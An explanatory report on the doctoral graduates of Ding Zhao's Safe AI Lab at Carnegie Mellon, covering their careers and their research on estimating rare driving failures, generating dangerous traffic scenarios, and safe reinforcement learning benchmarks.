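# The doctoral graduates of Ding Zhao's Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon and their research influence

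## The lab and where its doctoral graduates went

The Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh studies how to make learning systems, mostly self-driving cars and robots, safe and dependable in conditions they were not trained for. Ding Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering, directs the lab. He joined CMU in 2018, and his doctoral graduates since then include Mansur Arief, Wenhao Ding, Zuxin Liu, Mengdi Xu, Peide Huang and Jiacheng Zhu. Arief and Xu are now professors. The other four took research jobs in industry, at NVIDIA, Salesforce, Google DeepMind and Meta.

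### Training and testing a driving policy

Much of the lab's work builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. To train a program to merge a car onto a motorway, for example, engineers build a software simulation of the road and its traffic and let the program attempt the merge many thousands of times. It earns reward for joining the traffic smoothly and loses reward for braking hard or hitting something. The training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in the positions and speeds of the nearby cars and returns a steering angle and a pedal setting.

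Practice in a simulator is cheap and safe, but simulated drivers only roughly match real ones. They might always leave a gap, while some drivers on a real motorway speed up to close it. Rain might also double the distance the car needs to stop. Researchers call this difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it later faces distribution shift. It makes good performance in the simulator weak evidence of how the policy will perform on the road.

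The same merge illustrates most of the six graduates' work. Arief estimated how often such a policy would crash when crashes are very rare, and Ding generated traffic likely to make it crash. Liu studied how to train a policy while keeping collisions under a fixed limit, and Xu worked on policies that adapt to new tasks. Huang studied which practice situations to present and in what order. Zhu worked on the mathematics of moving step by step from one set of conditions to another.

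Zhao's doctoral dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), written at the University of Michigan under Huei Peng, was about estimating crash rates. A simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so a reliable estimate takes an enormous number of runs. Zhao's method makes risky events more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for that change. Innovators Under 35's *Ding Zhao*, a profile accompanying a 2021 award from MIT Technology Review, explains the method with the example of a car cutting in ahead of another. Researchers collect a large number of human lane changes, fit a probability distribution to them, shift it towards the risky ones, and correct the estimate at the end.

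As a made-up example, suppose one lane change in 10,000 on the road is a dangerously tight cut-in, compared with one in 10 in the distorted simulator. Tight cut-ins are then a thousand times too common in the simulator, so the correction counts each crash that follows one as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, keeps the estimate right on average and needs far fewer runs.

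According to Innovators Under 35, the speed-up is as much as 10,000 times, depending on the scenario, and the dissertation is widely regarded as the first statistically rigorous way to test automated vehicles. Award profiles tend to be generous, and importance sampling is decades older than self-driving cars, so it is safer to say that Zhao was early in applying it to them.

### Zhao's aims for the lab

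The lab's present aims are much wider than the thesis. On its homepage the CMU Safe AI Lab gives its mission as to "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale", and lists four areas of research:

- systems that cope with environments they have not seen
- decisions under critical constraints, which is the area the lab labels "AI Safety"
- "critical digital twins", meaning generative models for settings where data are scarce
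- "physical AI" for transportation and healthcare

According to the CMU Robotics Institute, where Zhao holds a courtesy appointment, he also wants AI to be explainable, verifiable and human-centric, and his industrial partners include Ford, Uber, Toyota, Bosch and Google Brain. The lab mostly works on safety in the engineering sense, such as preventing a car from hitting someone or a robot from failing in a hospital. It focuses much less on AI systems escaping human control, which is what many people now take "AI safety" to mean.

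Zhao also aims to train 10 future professors, 100 industry professionals through sponsored projects, and 1,000 students in classrooms over the decade. The classroom students presumably come from his courses, which include one each on trustworthy AI, control for robotics, and AI for the humanities. He reports that he is "70% x 78% x 58.4% away from the goal."

Read literally, the line means that 70% of the professors are still missing, and it puts the tally at 3 professors, 22 professionals and 416 students. If Zhao meant the distance covered and not the distance left, the tally is 7, 78 and 584. Both readings give whole numbers of people, so the arithmetic cannot settle it. (Multiplying the three figures, as the crosses invite, gives about 32% of nothing in particular.)

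The second reading seems more likely, because people who publish a progress figure usually want to show progress. But the line is undated, and the same homepage still lists Huang as a student, so at least part of the page predates his graduation in December 2024. Zhao also does not explain whom he counts as a future professor. Of the six graduates, only Arief and Xu have professorships, and neither had one before 2025. A count of seven would have to include other alumni, or people Zhao expected to become professors.

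### The six graduates

Information about their careers comes mostly from their homepages and their employers' staff pages, which vary a lot in precision. Huang dates every post to the day. Xu gives months, and Tsinghua University's page *Xu Mengdi* matches them. Arief's dated news log ends in October 2024. The evidence for his current post, at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM) in Saudi Arabia, is the university's staff page *Dr. Mansur Arief*.

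Ding's NVIDIA profile, *Wenhao Ding*, gives the year of his doctorate but not the year he was hired. An older NVIDIA page, also titled *Wenhao Ding*, describes his doctoral research in more detail and still lists him as a student. Zhu gives no years for his doctorate or his posts, and Salesforce's *Zuxin Liu* gives none for Liu's. The most recent indication of Liu's whereabouts is a footnote in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026).

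| Graduate | Doctorate and subject | Posts since | Source and its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansur Arief | 2023; thesis *Certifiable Evaluation for Safe Intelligent Autonomy* | Stanford: postdoc from June 2023, later research engineer. KFUPM: assistant professor, from 2025 or later | Arief, to October 2024; KFUPM, undated |
| Wenhao Ding | 2024; generating dangerous driving scenarios, causal reinforcement learning | NVIDIA: research scientist, start date not given | Ding, undated, 2024 or later; NVIDIA, undated, older |
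| Zuxin Liu | Year not given; machine learning and embodied agents | Salesforce AI Research: research scientist, dates not given. Has probably left; new post unknown | Salesforce, undated; Yao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Mengdi Xu | 2024; adaptable generalist robots | Stanford: postdoc from June 2024. Tsinghua: assistant professor from September 2025 | Xu, to February 2026 |
| Peide Huang | December 2024; reinforcement learning, with training environments that change as the learner does | Apple: research scientist, May 2024 to September 2025. Google DeepMind: research scientist from 29 September 2025 | Huang, undated, after September 2025 |
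| Jiacheng Zhu | Year not given; machine learning and statistics | MIT: postdoc. Meta Superintelligence Labs: research scientist. No dates for either | Zhu, undated, 2026 or later |

Liu's row is the least certain. Salesforce describes him as a current research scientist who works on large language model agents, including training the company's xLAM models. But Yao and colleagues, who include both Liu and Zhao, note that Liu contributed "while at Salesforce AI Research" and do not name a new employer. Authors normally use "while at" for someone who has since moved.

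The same paper lists Zhu at MIT, but his homepage, which already includes a 2026 publication, says he works at Meta. Affiliations on papers often record where someone did the work rather than where they are now.

Sources differ on Arief's title at Stanford. In a welcome note for new faculty, KFUPM calls him executive director of Stanford's Center for AI Safety from 2023 to 2025. Arief's own accounts from those years describe a more junior position. According to his news log, he joined the Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab, Mykel Kochenderfer's group, as a postdoc on 1 June 2023, and his résumé gives the same title. A 2024 workshop profile, *Mansur Arief*, still lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. He later became a research engineer at Stanford, with a joint appointment at Mineral-X, a group there concerned with critical minerals.

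The Stanford Center for AI Safety's own documents do not fit KFUPM's dates either. In 2024 its *Affiliates Program* listed Duncan Eddy, executive director, as the contact, and by February 2026 the center listed Kiana Jafari under that title. The agenda in its *Annual Meeting 2025* lists Arief, without a title, for both the welcome and the closing remarks on 22 September 2025, which is the sort of job an executive director does. The evidence is too thin for even a best guess, but the documents are all compatible with Arief running the center for part of 2025, between Eddy and Jafari, and with KFUPM applying his last title to his whole stay.

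Huang's dates are exact, and they show him starting at Apple almost seven months before his doctorate formally ended.

Several of the six have received honours. CMU's mechanical engineering department gave Xu its Best PhD Dissertation Award for 2024, and in 2023 the Robotics: Science and Systems conference selected her for "Pioneers", its programme for early-career researchers. Zhu received a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship in 2022. The University of Virginia chose Arief for its 2024 Rising Stars workshop on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by computers. Huang and Xu each share a best-paper award from a 2025 robotics workshop, Huang for work at Apple and Xu for work at Stanford.

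The lab's homepage lists a postdoctoral researcher, Xingyu Liu, who works on robotics and computer vision, and nine doctoral students besides Huang. Three of the nine, Yihang Yao, Zhepeng Cen and Haohong Lin, are the first three names on the 2026 paper with Liu and Zhu.

### Placement, continuation and outside uptake

A lab can have influence in at least three ways, and each needs its own evidence. Placement is the easiest to check. People Zhao trained now hold posts in which they choose problems, hire and teach, and the table covers most of this. Xu already lists three doctoral students of her own at Tsinghua, two who started in 2025 and one in 2026.

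A graduate counts as continuing their doctoral work if they still study the same problem or use the same methods. A job title doesn't show this. Arief, at KFUPM, lists among his interests both rare-event simulation, his old subject, and supply chains for critical minerals, a new one. The first publication on Zhu's homepage is now Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents handle command-line tasks, which is very different from his doctoral work.

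According to Zhao's Innovators Under 35 profile, evaluation methods from his research at Mcity, a test site for connected vehicles, went into Mcity's first white paper and then into the industry's testing protocol. The white paper does not count as outside uptake, which is the use of the lab's ideas by researchers or companies with no tie to it, because Zhao did the research at Mcity. Adoption by the wider industry would count, but the profile does not name a company or a protocol.

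Co-authorship is poor evidence that outsiders have taken up the lab's work, because co-authors are already connected to each other. For example, Zhu's homepage lists a 2025 paper about mixing training data for models that handle both images and text. Zhao is not an author, but six of the ten authors came from one circle of collaborators: Ding, Liu, Xu, Zhu, and two earlier co-authors of Zhao's, Jielin Qiu and Laixi Shi. Counting only employers would make it look as if several institutions had taken up the subject. The paper by Yao and colleagues similarly spans five institutions, with Zhao as the last author.

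Citation counts have a different weakness in that they weight every mention equally. Yao and colleagues cite nine works together to support the statement that reinforcement learning has spread to tasks with many turns of interaction. They also cite a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues because they train their own agent with its algorithm, GRPO. Only the GRPO paper was taken up in any useful sense, but each of the ten papers gains one citation.

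A person's citation total measures influence even less clearly. KFUPM lists 417 citations for Arief and an h-index of 11, meaning that 11 of his papers have at least 11 citations each. His publications include a survey of dangerous-scenario generation, and people often cite a survey for its overview of the field without using any method in it. Ding co-wrote that survey, so adding up the graduates' totals would count its citations twice. The totals also include citations by the lab's own members.

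Stronger evidence would come from a team that has no joint papers or shared employer with the lab's researchers, runs one of the lab's methods in its own experiments, and reports the results, good or bad. Even a careful search will miss some use of the lab's methods. If engineers at Ford or Toyota adopted one of its testing methods in-house, they would have no reason to publish, so no citation index would record it.

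## Estimating and generating rare driving failures: Mansur Arief, Wenhao Ding, Henry Lam and Bo Li

Arief's task is to estimate how often a driving policy fails, while Ding's is to generate situations in which it fails. Even if a car crashes in nine out of ten generated situations, engineers can't infer its crash rate on a real road, because nobody knows how often those situations occur there. Engineers also can't work out what to fix from an accurate crash rate alone.

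### Estimating a failure rate

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run the simulator many times and count the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, the estimate from n runs has a standard error of about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) relative to p. Reducing that relative error to 10% requires 100/p runs. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs.

Importance sampling, the method from Zhao's thesis, cuts this number. Write f(x) for the probability density of traffic conditions x in normal driving, and g(x) for the density in the distorted traffic that engineers draw from. They draw n conditions from g, run the simulator on each, and compute

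estimate = (1/n) × Σ 1{failure at xᵢ} × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where 1{failure} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio f/g is the correction factor, one thousandth in the earlier cut-in example. The correction works only if g can produce every failure that f can.

As a made-up example, suppose only the crosswind varies between runs, with positive numbers for gusts to the right. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car crashes whenever the gust exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. If the bell curve is centred on 4.75 instead, half the runs crash, and each crash gets a very small weight (about 1 in 79,000 for a gust of exactly 4.75). About 540 runs then give the 10% error that took 100 million before.

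The Safe AI Lab's *Rigorous Evaluation of Intelligent Robots*, a summary of this line of work, reports speed-ups on models of real traffic: 2,000 to 20,000 times for lane changes and 300 to 100,000 times for following another car.

But a badly chosen g can give a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the car also crashes in gusts below −4.75, so the true rate is two in a million. A sampler centred on 4.75 would draw such a gust about once in 10²¹ runs. Its estimate would be about one in a million, with a small error bar, and nothing in the data would show that it had missed half the crash probability.

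### Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tried to rule out this silent underestimate for black-box systems, which engineers can run but can't analyse from the inside. Their method has four steps:

1. **Learn the failure region.** Engineers run the simulator on a first batch of conditions and train a neural network to predict which conditions lead to failure.
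2. **Enclose it from outside.** The network will get parts of the boundary wrong, so they lower its threshold until it calls a condition safe only where the earlier safe runs support that. The region left over contains all the true failures, plus some safe conditions.
3. **Find the dominating points.** These are the conditions in the enclosed region that are locally closest to normal traffic, and so the likeliest ways to fail. The crosswind example has two, at 4.75 and −4.75. An optimisation program finds the closest point, rules out the part of the region that this point covers, and searches the rest until nothing remains.
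4. **Sample around them.** Engineers centre a bell curve on each dominating point, draw from the mixture, and apply the formula above.

The method assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) or a mixture of several. It also assumes that failures are "orthogonally monotone", meaning that if some condition causes a failure, raising any of that condition's inputs will also cause one. The second step relies on this assumption, because one safe run then proves that every milder condition is safe too.

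This assumption is plausible for how hard the car ahead brakes. It is less plausible for a cut-in, where a very fast car may be gone before anyone can hit it. The two-sided crosswind example also violates the assumption, since a gust of −5 causes a crash and a gust of 0 doesn't.

The certificate limits only how far the failure rate can be underestimated. The enclosed region is larger than the true one, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. With high probability, the estimate won't fall below the true rate by more than a chosen percentage. The number of runs required grows with a power of log(1/p), rather than with 1/p as in plain simulation. Arief and colleagues call the certificate "relaxed" because it allows overestimates. Overestimating is the better mistake when approving a car, though a very loose bound could cause a safe car to be rejected.

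The guarantee also holds only for the simulator and traffic model used. The simulator determines what counts as a failure, and the traffic model supplies f. In the one-sided crosswind example, if real gusts had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, crashes would be nearly eight times as common. Running more simulations would not reveal this, because every run would use the wrong f. Rare failures depend on the far tail of a distribution, where data are scarcest.

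### Generating scenarios with a causal graph

Ding's task was difficult for a different reason, because most crashes happen only when several conditions occur together, and a program that moves cars at random seldom produces that combination. For example, a parked van might hide a pedestrian from an approaching car until it is too late to brake. A generator trained only on recorded positions can memorise where the van stood without learning that the van matters because it blocks the view.

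*CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave the generator this knowledge directly. A person draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the pedestrian scenario, one arrow runs from the parked vehicle to the test car, and others run from the test car and the pedestrian to the collision, while bystanding vehicles have no arrows.

The generator then builds a scene one object at a time, under two restrictions that Ding and colleagues call masks. The order mask stops it from adding an object until all of that object's causes are in the scene. The visibility mask hides everything except an object's causes while the generator chooses how that object moves. A simulator runs the finished scene and scores it 1 if the test car comes within a set distance of another object, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to build scenes that score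 higher.

Ding and colleagues tested it on three scenarios in a two-dimensional simulator. The collision rates were:

| Generator | Intersection | Pedestrian crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, no masks | 29% | 35% | 53% |
| Order mask only | 69% | 57% | 88% |
| CausalAF, both masks | 98% | 83% | 91% |
| Learning to Collide, Ding's earlier method | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| STRIVE, an outside method | 64% | 55% | 67% |

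They write that the order mask alone helps only a little, but in their figures it accounts for roughly half the gain or more in every scenario. The margins are less reliable than the ranking, because one reported spread, ±0.84 around a rate of 0.29, is too large to be the standard deviation of a number between 0 and 1.

The masks also made the generator robust to irrelevant vehicles. As Ding and colleagues added more of them, up to 16, the version without masks got steadily worse, but CausalAF did not.

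The generated scenes were also useful for training. Four driving policies trained on ordinary traffic crashed in 80% to 98% of CausalAF's scenes. After training on such scenes, the same four kinds of policy crashed in 7% to 16% of them. The improvement extended to scenes from two of Ding's earlier generators, where crash rates fell from between 44% and 87% to at most 6%. Crash rates in ordinary traffic did not rise.

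The test suited the method, though. The car under attack simply braked for anything its radar detected ahead within a certain range, so it would crash only if something blocked its view or left it too little room, and the hand-drawn graphs describe those situations. Ding and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the graph is always correct. They also prove that a more accurate graph makes collisions more likely, but the proof assumes much the same thing about each object separately.

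### A common test for generators and policies

By 2022 many groups had scenario generators, and each tested its own on its own simulator. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) put four generators and four driving policies on one platform so that people could compare them. Chejian Xu, who shares first authorship with Ding, is from Bo Li's group at the University of Illinois and is not the lab's Mengdi Xu. Their second motive was that classical importance sampling can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems, and they warn that industry and US test agencies already use methods with this problem.

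SafeBench runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its eight scenario types, such as a car running a red light, come from US government crash research, and each has ten routes. The four generators produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues tested four policies on all of them and kept the 2,352 scenarios that made at least two of the policies crash.

Each policy gets an overall score between 0 and 1, which combines ten measures of safety, progress and smoothness:

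| Policy's training algorithm | Ordinary scenarios | Dangerous scenarios | Collision rate in dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 83% |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | not given here |

The scores drop sharply in the dangerous scenarios, partly because Xu and colleagues had selected those scenarios for making these same policies crash. The collision rates of 60% to 83% are therefore useful for ranking the policies, but they don't indicate how often any of them would crash on a road. Xu and colleagues also conclude that good ordinary driving trades off against safety in dangerous situations. SAC fits this conclusion, with the best ordinary score and the worst dangerous one, but DDPG doesn't, because it did badly at both.

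Before selection, Ding's Learning to Collide was the weakest of the four generators, causing collisions in 49% of its scenarios. The best, an outside method that searches for dangerous trajectories under realistic constraints, caused them in 73%. Learning to Collide was made for one scenario type, and Xu and colleagues had extended it to all eight, which may explain some of the gap. CausalAF was not among the four.

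SafeBench also attacks the software that recognises objects. Changes to the type, colour and rotation of objects cut the average precision of a detector using only lidar (laser ranging) from about 87% to 60% on moderately hard cases. A detector that combined lidar with camera images started lower, at 77%, but fell only to 62%.

### What later generators changed

CausalAF is now several years old, and newer generators work with recorded traffic and many interacting cars. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) criticise CausalAF and DiffScene, a 2025 generator by Li and Zhao, for not explicitly modelling which road user should become dangerous.

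CounterScene starts from a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and looks for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a driver who waited at a junction. When paths cross, it scores each candidate by dividing relative speed by the sum of half a second and the gap between the two arrival times. It then steers the highest-scoring candidate towards the point of conflict and shrinks the time gap, while a learned traffic model simulates how everyone else reacts.

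In 100 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of cases over the longest time spans, 8 to 10 seconds. Jing and colleagues compare this with 12.3% for what they call the strongest baseline, CCDiff, a 2024 method that Zhao co-developed. CCDiff was the most realistic of the older methods, but STRIVE caused more collisions, at 15.3%. On a second dataset, CCDiff caused more collisions than CounterScene at 3 and 5 seconds and tied with it at 7, but produced less realistic traffic.

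Choosing the right car mattered mainly for realism. With the rest of the system held fixed, CounterScene's choice of car produced a collision rate of 11%, compared with 10% for a random choice, but the resulting paths stayed much closer to the recorded ones. Jing and colleagues did not run CausalAF, so their results support the criticism of it only indirectly.

### The collaborations with Lam and Li

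Henry Lam, who works on simulation theory at Columbia University, supplied much of the mathematics behind the lab's failure estimates. He and Zhao had published together by 2015, while Zhao was still a doctoral student. In 2016 and 2017 Lam led a University of Michigan project on accelerated evaluation and a certificate system for automated vehicles. From February 2019 to January 2022 he and Zhao shared a National Science Foundation grant on learning about rare events, with Zhao as lead investigator. The grant supported Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation.

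People also moved between the groups. Three of that paper's eight authors, Zhiyuan Huang, Yuanlu Bai and Shengyi He, were Lam's doctoral students, and Huang's first job after graduating was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon. Lam has also studied what happens when the tail of the input model is wrong, which is the weakness in the crosswind example.

Bo Li specializes in adversarial robustness, or how systems behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Her joint papers with the lab run from 2021 to at least 2025 and include CausalAF, SafeBench, DiffScene and a survey of scenario generation written with both Ding and Arief. Her group also works on certified robustness, proving that a system's output cannot change under a specified range of disturbances. The certificates from the work with Lam apply instead to an estimate of a system's failure rate.

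The two collaborations overlapped in a 2022 paper that Arief wrote with Lam, Li, Zhao and others on using importance sampling to test perception systems. Lam and Li also worked with Mengdi Xu on a group-robust learning method, and Li worked with Zhu on data augmentation.

### Arief's later research

At Stanford, Arief kept studying failures but used different tools. With Harrison Delecki, Mykel Kochenderfer and others, he wrote a paper on sampling failures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. The researchers train it in rounds to produce trajectories closer and closer to failure. Such a model can represent oddly shaped sets of failures that a few bell curves would fit badly, but it lacks the kind of certificate his doctoral method had.

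Arief's other main subject at Stanford, lithium supply, was new to him. He and his colleagues modelled it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for making a series of decisions without knowing the full situation. For example, a planner might have to choose which mines to open before knowing how much lithium each deposit holds. Arief also worked on geothermal exploration and on steering drills underground. These projects reflect his interest in decisions under uncertainty, but they are not about estimating rare failures.

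Arief continued to work on rare-event simulation. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, the journal version of his doctoral method, written with Bai and colleagues, lists him at KFUPM's industrial and systems engineering department. He first submitted a journal version in November 2021, so this is mostly doctoral work that took years to reach print.

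### Ding's work with NVIDIA

Ding stayed closer to his doctoral subject at first. RealGen (2024), which he wrote with Zhao and researchers including NVIDIA's Yulong Cao and Marco Pavone, generates traffic by retrieval. A user supplies or looks up example scenes, such as a few recorded cut-ins, and the model combines their behaviour into a new scene. Users can request a kind of traffic, including crashes, without retraining the model. RealGen replaces CausalAF's hand-drawn graph with examples, which are easier to supply but contain no explanation of why a situation is dangerous.

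He was then one of about 40 co-authors on Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that NVIDIA introduced in 2025. This was a bigger change, because Alpamayo drives the car, whereas CausalAF generated scenarios to make the driving system fail. Alpamayo's vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence about what the car will do and why. A diffusion model conditioned on Cosmos-Reason then generates the path.

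NVIDIA's team reported up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and a response time of 99 milliseconds in a test vehicle. The team calls the written explanations "chains of causation", which recalls Ding's thesis, but the paper has so many authors that this isn't evidence the idea was his.

An explanation is useful for safety only if it is related to how the car drives. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the camera images fixed and rewrote the model's explanation, for instance from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the road was clear. They then measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement caused by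 merely paraphrasing the explanation.

Reversing the explanation's meaning moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did, and this held across benchmarks and model designs. Blanking out the cameras is a drastic change, so a much smaller effect could still matter on the road. But if the explanation governs the driving, changing it from "stop" to "carry on" should also have a drastic effect.

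Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object a model had named as its reason, then had the model reason and plan again. They did this for 164 objects with Alpamayo-R1 and 157 with Alpamayo-1.5. Overall, they conclude that the models' explanations are only weakly tied to their driving.

The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's original paper describes a reinforcement learning stage for R1 and reports that it made the model's explanations and actions 37% more consistent. That consistency doesn't show that the explanations control the actions. A model can write "slowing for the pedestrian" and slow down because the same images led to both, even if the sentence has almost no effect on the braking.

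## Learning under safety limits and on new tasks: Zuxin Liu and Mengdi Xu

Liu's doctoral research was about how to train a policy to do its job well while keeping to a safety limit, whereas Arief and Ding tested driving policies that other people had already trained.

### Safe reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one score. An engineer who wants a car to merge quickly without near misses has to subtract a penalty for each near miss and guess how large to make it. If the penalty is too small, the car accepts near misses for the sake of speed, and if it is too large, the car never merges. Safe reinforcement learning keeps two totals, a reward and a cost, and puts a limit on the cost:

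maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and κ is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process.

As a made-up example, suppose the cost counts near misses per drive, the limit is 5, and the car has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
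| Pushy | 95 | 8 |
| Steady | 80 | 4 |
| Timid | 40 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the pushy policy, which breaks the limit, while safe reinforcement learning picks the steady one. A policy that drives pushily on a random quarter of its trips and steadily on the rest would do better still. Its average reward is 83.75, and it averages exactly 5 near misses per trip, so it satisfies the definition even though a quarter of its trips average 8.

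The definition also allows a much worse case, in which 99 drives have zero cost and one has a cost of 500, because the average is still 5. *CAPSULE* (2026), which proposes a method based on control theory, criticises several standard algorithms because they are safe only on average, so violations can still occur.

### Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

The usual way to train under a limit is to apply a penalty, λ, to each unit of cost. The program maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the policy is over the limit and lowering it when the policy is under. In the example, the pushy policy scores highest when λ is below 3.75, and the steady one scores highest when λ is just above that. A small change in λ can therefore switch the program from one policy to the other, and training may swing back and forth between them.

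Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with a method, CVPO, that alternates between two steps:

1. **Work out better action probabilities (the E-step).** For each of a batch of remembered situations, the program samples some actions and estimates the future reward Q_r and future cost Q_c of each. It then reweights the current policy's probabilities, so that the new probability of action a in situation s is proportional to π(a|s) × exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η).
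2. **Teach them to the network (the M-step).** The program trains the policy network to reproduce the new probabilities, as in ordinary supervised learning, without letting it move too far from the old policy in one go.

The program recomputes λ and η in each E-step by solving a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one. The solution keeps the expected cost under the limit and the new probabilities close to the old ones. Suppose a car is equally likely to take a gap (Q_r = 10, Q_c = 4) or wait (Q_r = 6, Q_c = 1). If λ and η are both 2, the probability of waiting rises from 50% to 73%.

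Liu and colleagues prove that the E-step has an exact solution if some safe set of probabilities lies close enough to the current policy. They also bound how far the cost can exceed the limit after an M-step. But the E-step treats Q_c as known, when in practice a neural network estimates it. If the network underestimates the cost, an exact solution can still produce an unsafe policy. Liu and colleagues suggest better cost estimates as future work.

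They tested CVPO on five simulated tasks in which small robots circle a track, reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. It reached the same reward as the methods it was compared with, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations during training. Some of that gain comes from reusing old data, which several of the other methods discard after each update. CVPO also kept to the limit better than three methods that do reuse data.

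One of their conclusions is too strong. They write that CVPO satisfies the limit in each state, not only on average, because the third quartile of its costs late in training was below the limit. But up to a quarter of the measured costs could still have exceeded it.

### Small errors in what the robot senses

Policies that pass such tests can still be fragile. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and crossing them or speeding counts as unsafe. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside the safe zone.

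They then left the simulated world unchanged and altered only the robot's sensor readings, by at most 0.05 per reading for cars and 0.025 for the others. Their most surprising attack picks the false readings that lead the robot to earn the most reward. It works because the best safe policy already earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, so any policy that earns more must break it. Liu and colleagues call such policies, including the pushy driver, "tempting".

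The table gives the average cost per episode, from five training runs with 50 test episodes each. The limit was 5.

| Task | True readings | Random noise | Reward-seeking attack | Same attack after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 78.8 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
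| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks the robot's reward went up during the attack, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. The attack needs access to the policy network, which few real attackers would have. Random noise is more worrying in practice, because cheap sensors produce it without an attacker, and with noise alone the robot exceeded the safety limit in four tasks.

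Liu and colleagues mostly attacked a standard penalty-based algorithm, but CVPO also failed under attack. On Car-Circle, an attack designed to maximize cost raised CVPO's average cost from 0.02 to 98.

To fix this, they trained the robots on attacked readings from the start. This helped a great deal, as the last column shows, but the robots earned 11% to 49% less reward in normal conditions. The cost-seeking attack still pushed two tasks slightly over the limit.

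### Shared datasets and code

Trial and error is a bad way to learn safety on a real road, because the errors are collisions. Offline safe reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from recorded data. In 2023 the field had no common datasets for it, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released three packages:

- **FSRL** trains policies in simulation under different cost limits, to produce recordings that range from timid to reckless. CVPO is one of its algorithms.
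- **DSRL** holds the resulting datasets, more than 75,000 recorded episodes across 38 tasks: 21 with robots in Safety-Gymnasium, eight in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and nine in the driving simulator MetaDrive.
- **OSRL** contains working versions of the main offline algorithms, so that researchers can compare a new method with old ones without rewriting them.

The benchmark's first results were disappointing, including for Liu's own entry, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). CDT is a sequence model that predicts actions to match a target reward and a target cost. It broke the limit on 10 of the 23 datasets in the main results. A simpler method, which imitates only the recorded episodes that stayed within the limit, broke it on four but usually earned less reward.

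The scoring is also lenient. It averages cost over three limits, so a method can exceed one of them and still count as safe.

Outside researchers have taken up these packages more clearly than anything else Liu did at the lab. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026), who are at Iowa State University and have no apparent tie to the lab, ran CDT on 15 DSRL tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on eight of them, even when they set its target to a fifth of that limit. It stayed within the limit after they retrained it on data that their own method had selected and certified.

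In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), from several Korean institutions, reworked the data from DSRL, Liu's benchmark, for a different problem. Two of them, Jongmin Lee and Kee-Eung Kim, had some reason to distrust the benchmark, because they had earlier helped develop COptiDICE, an algorithm that had performed erratically on it.

Other recent papers use the packages as standard tools. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 38-task benchmark, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 17 of its tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the lab's versions of rival algorithms wherever these existed. FSRL appears less often in this literature, although every DSRL user depends on the recordings it produced.

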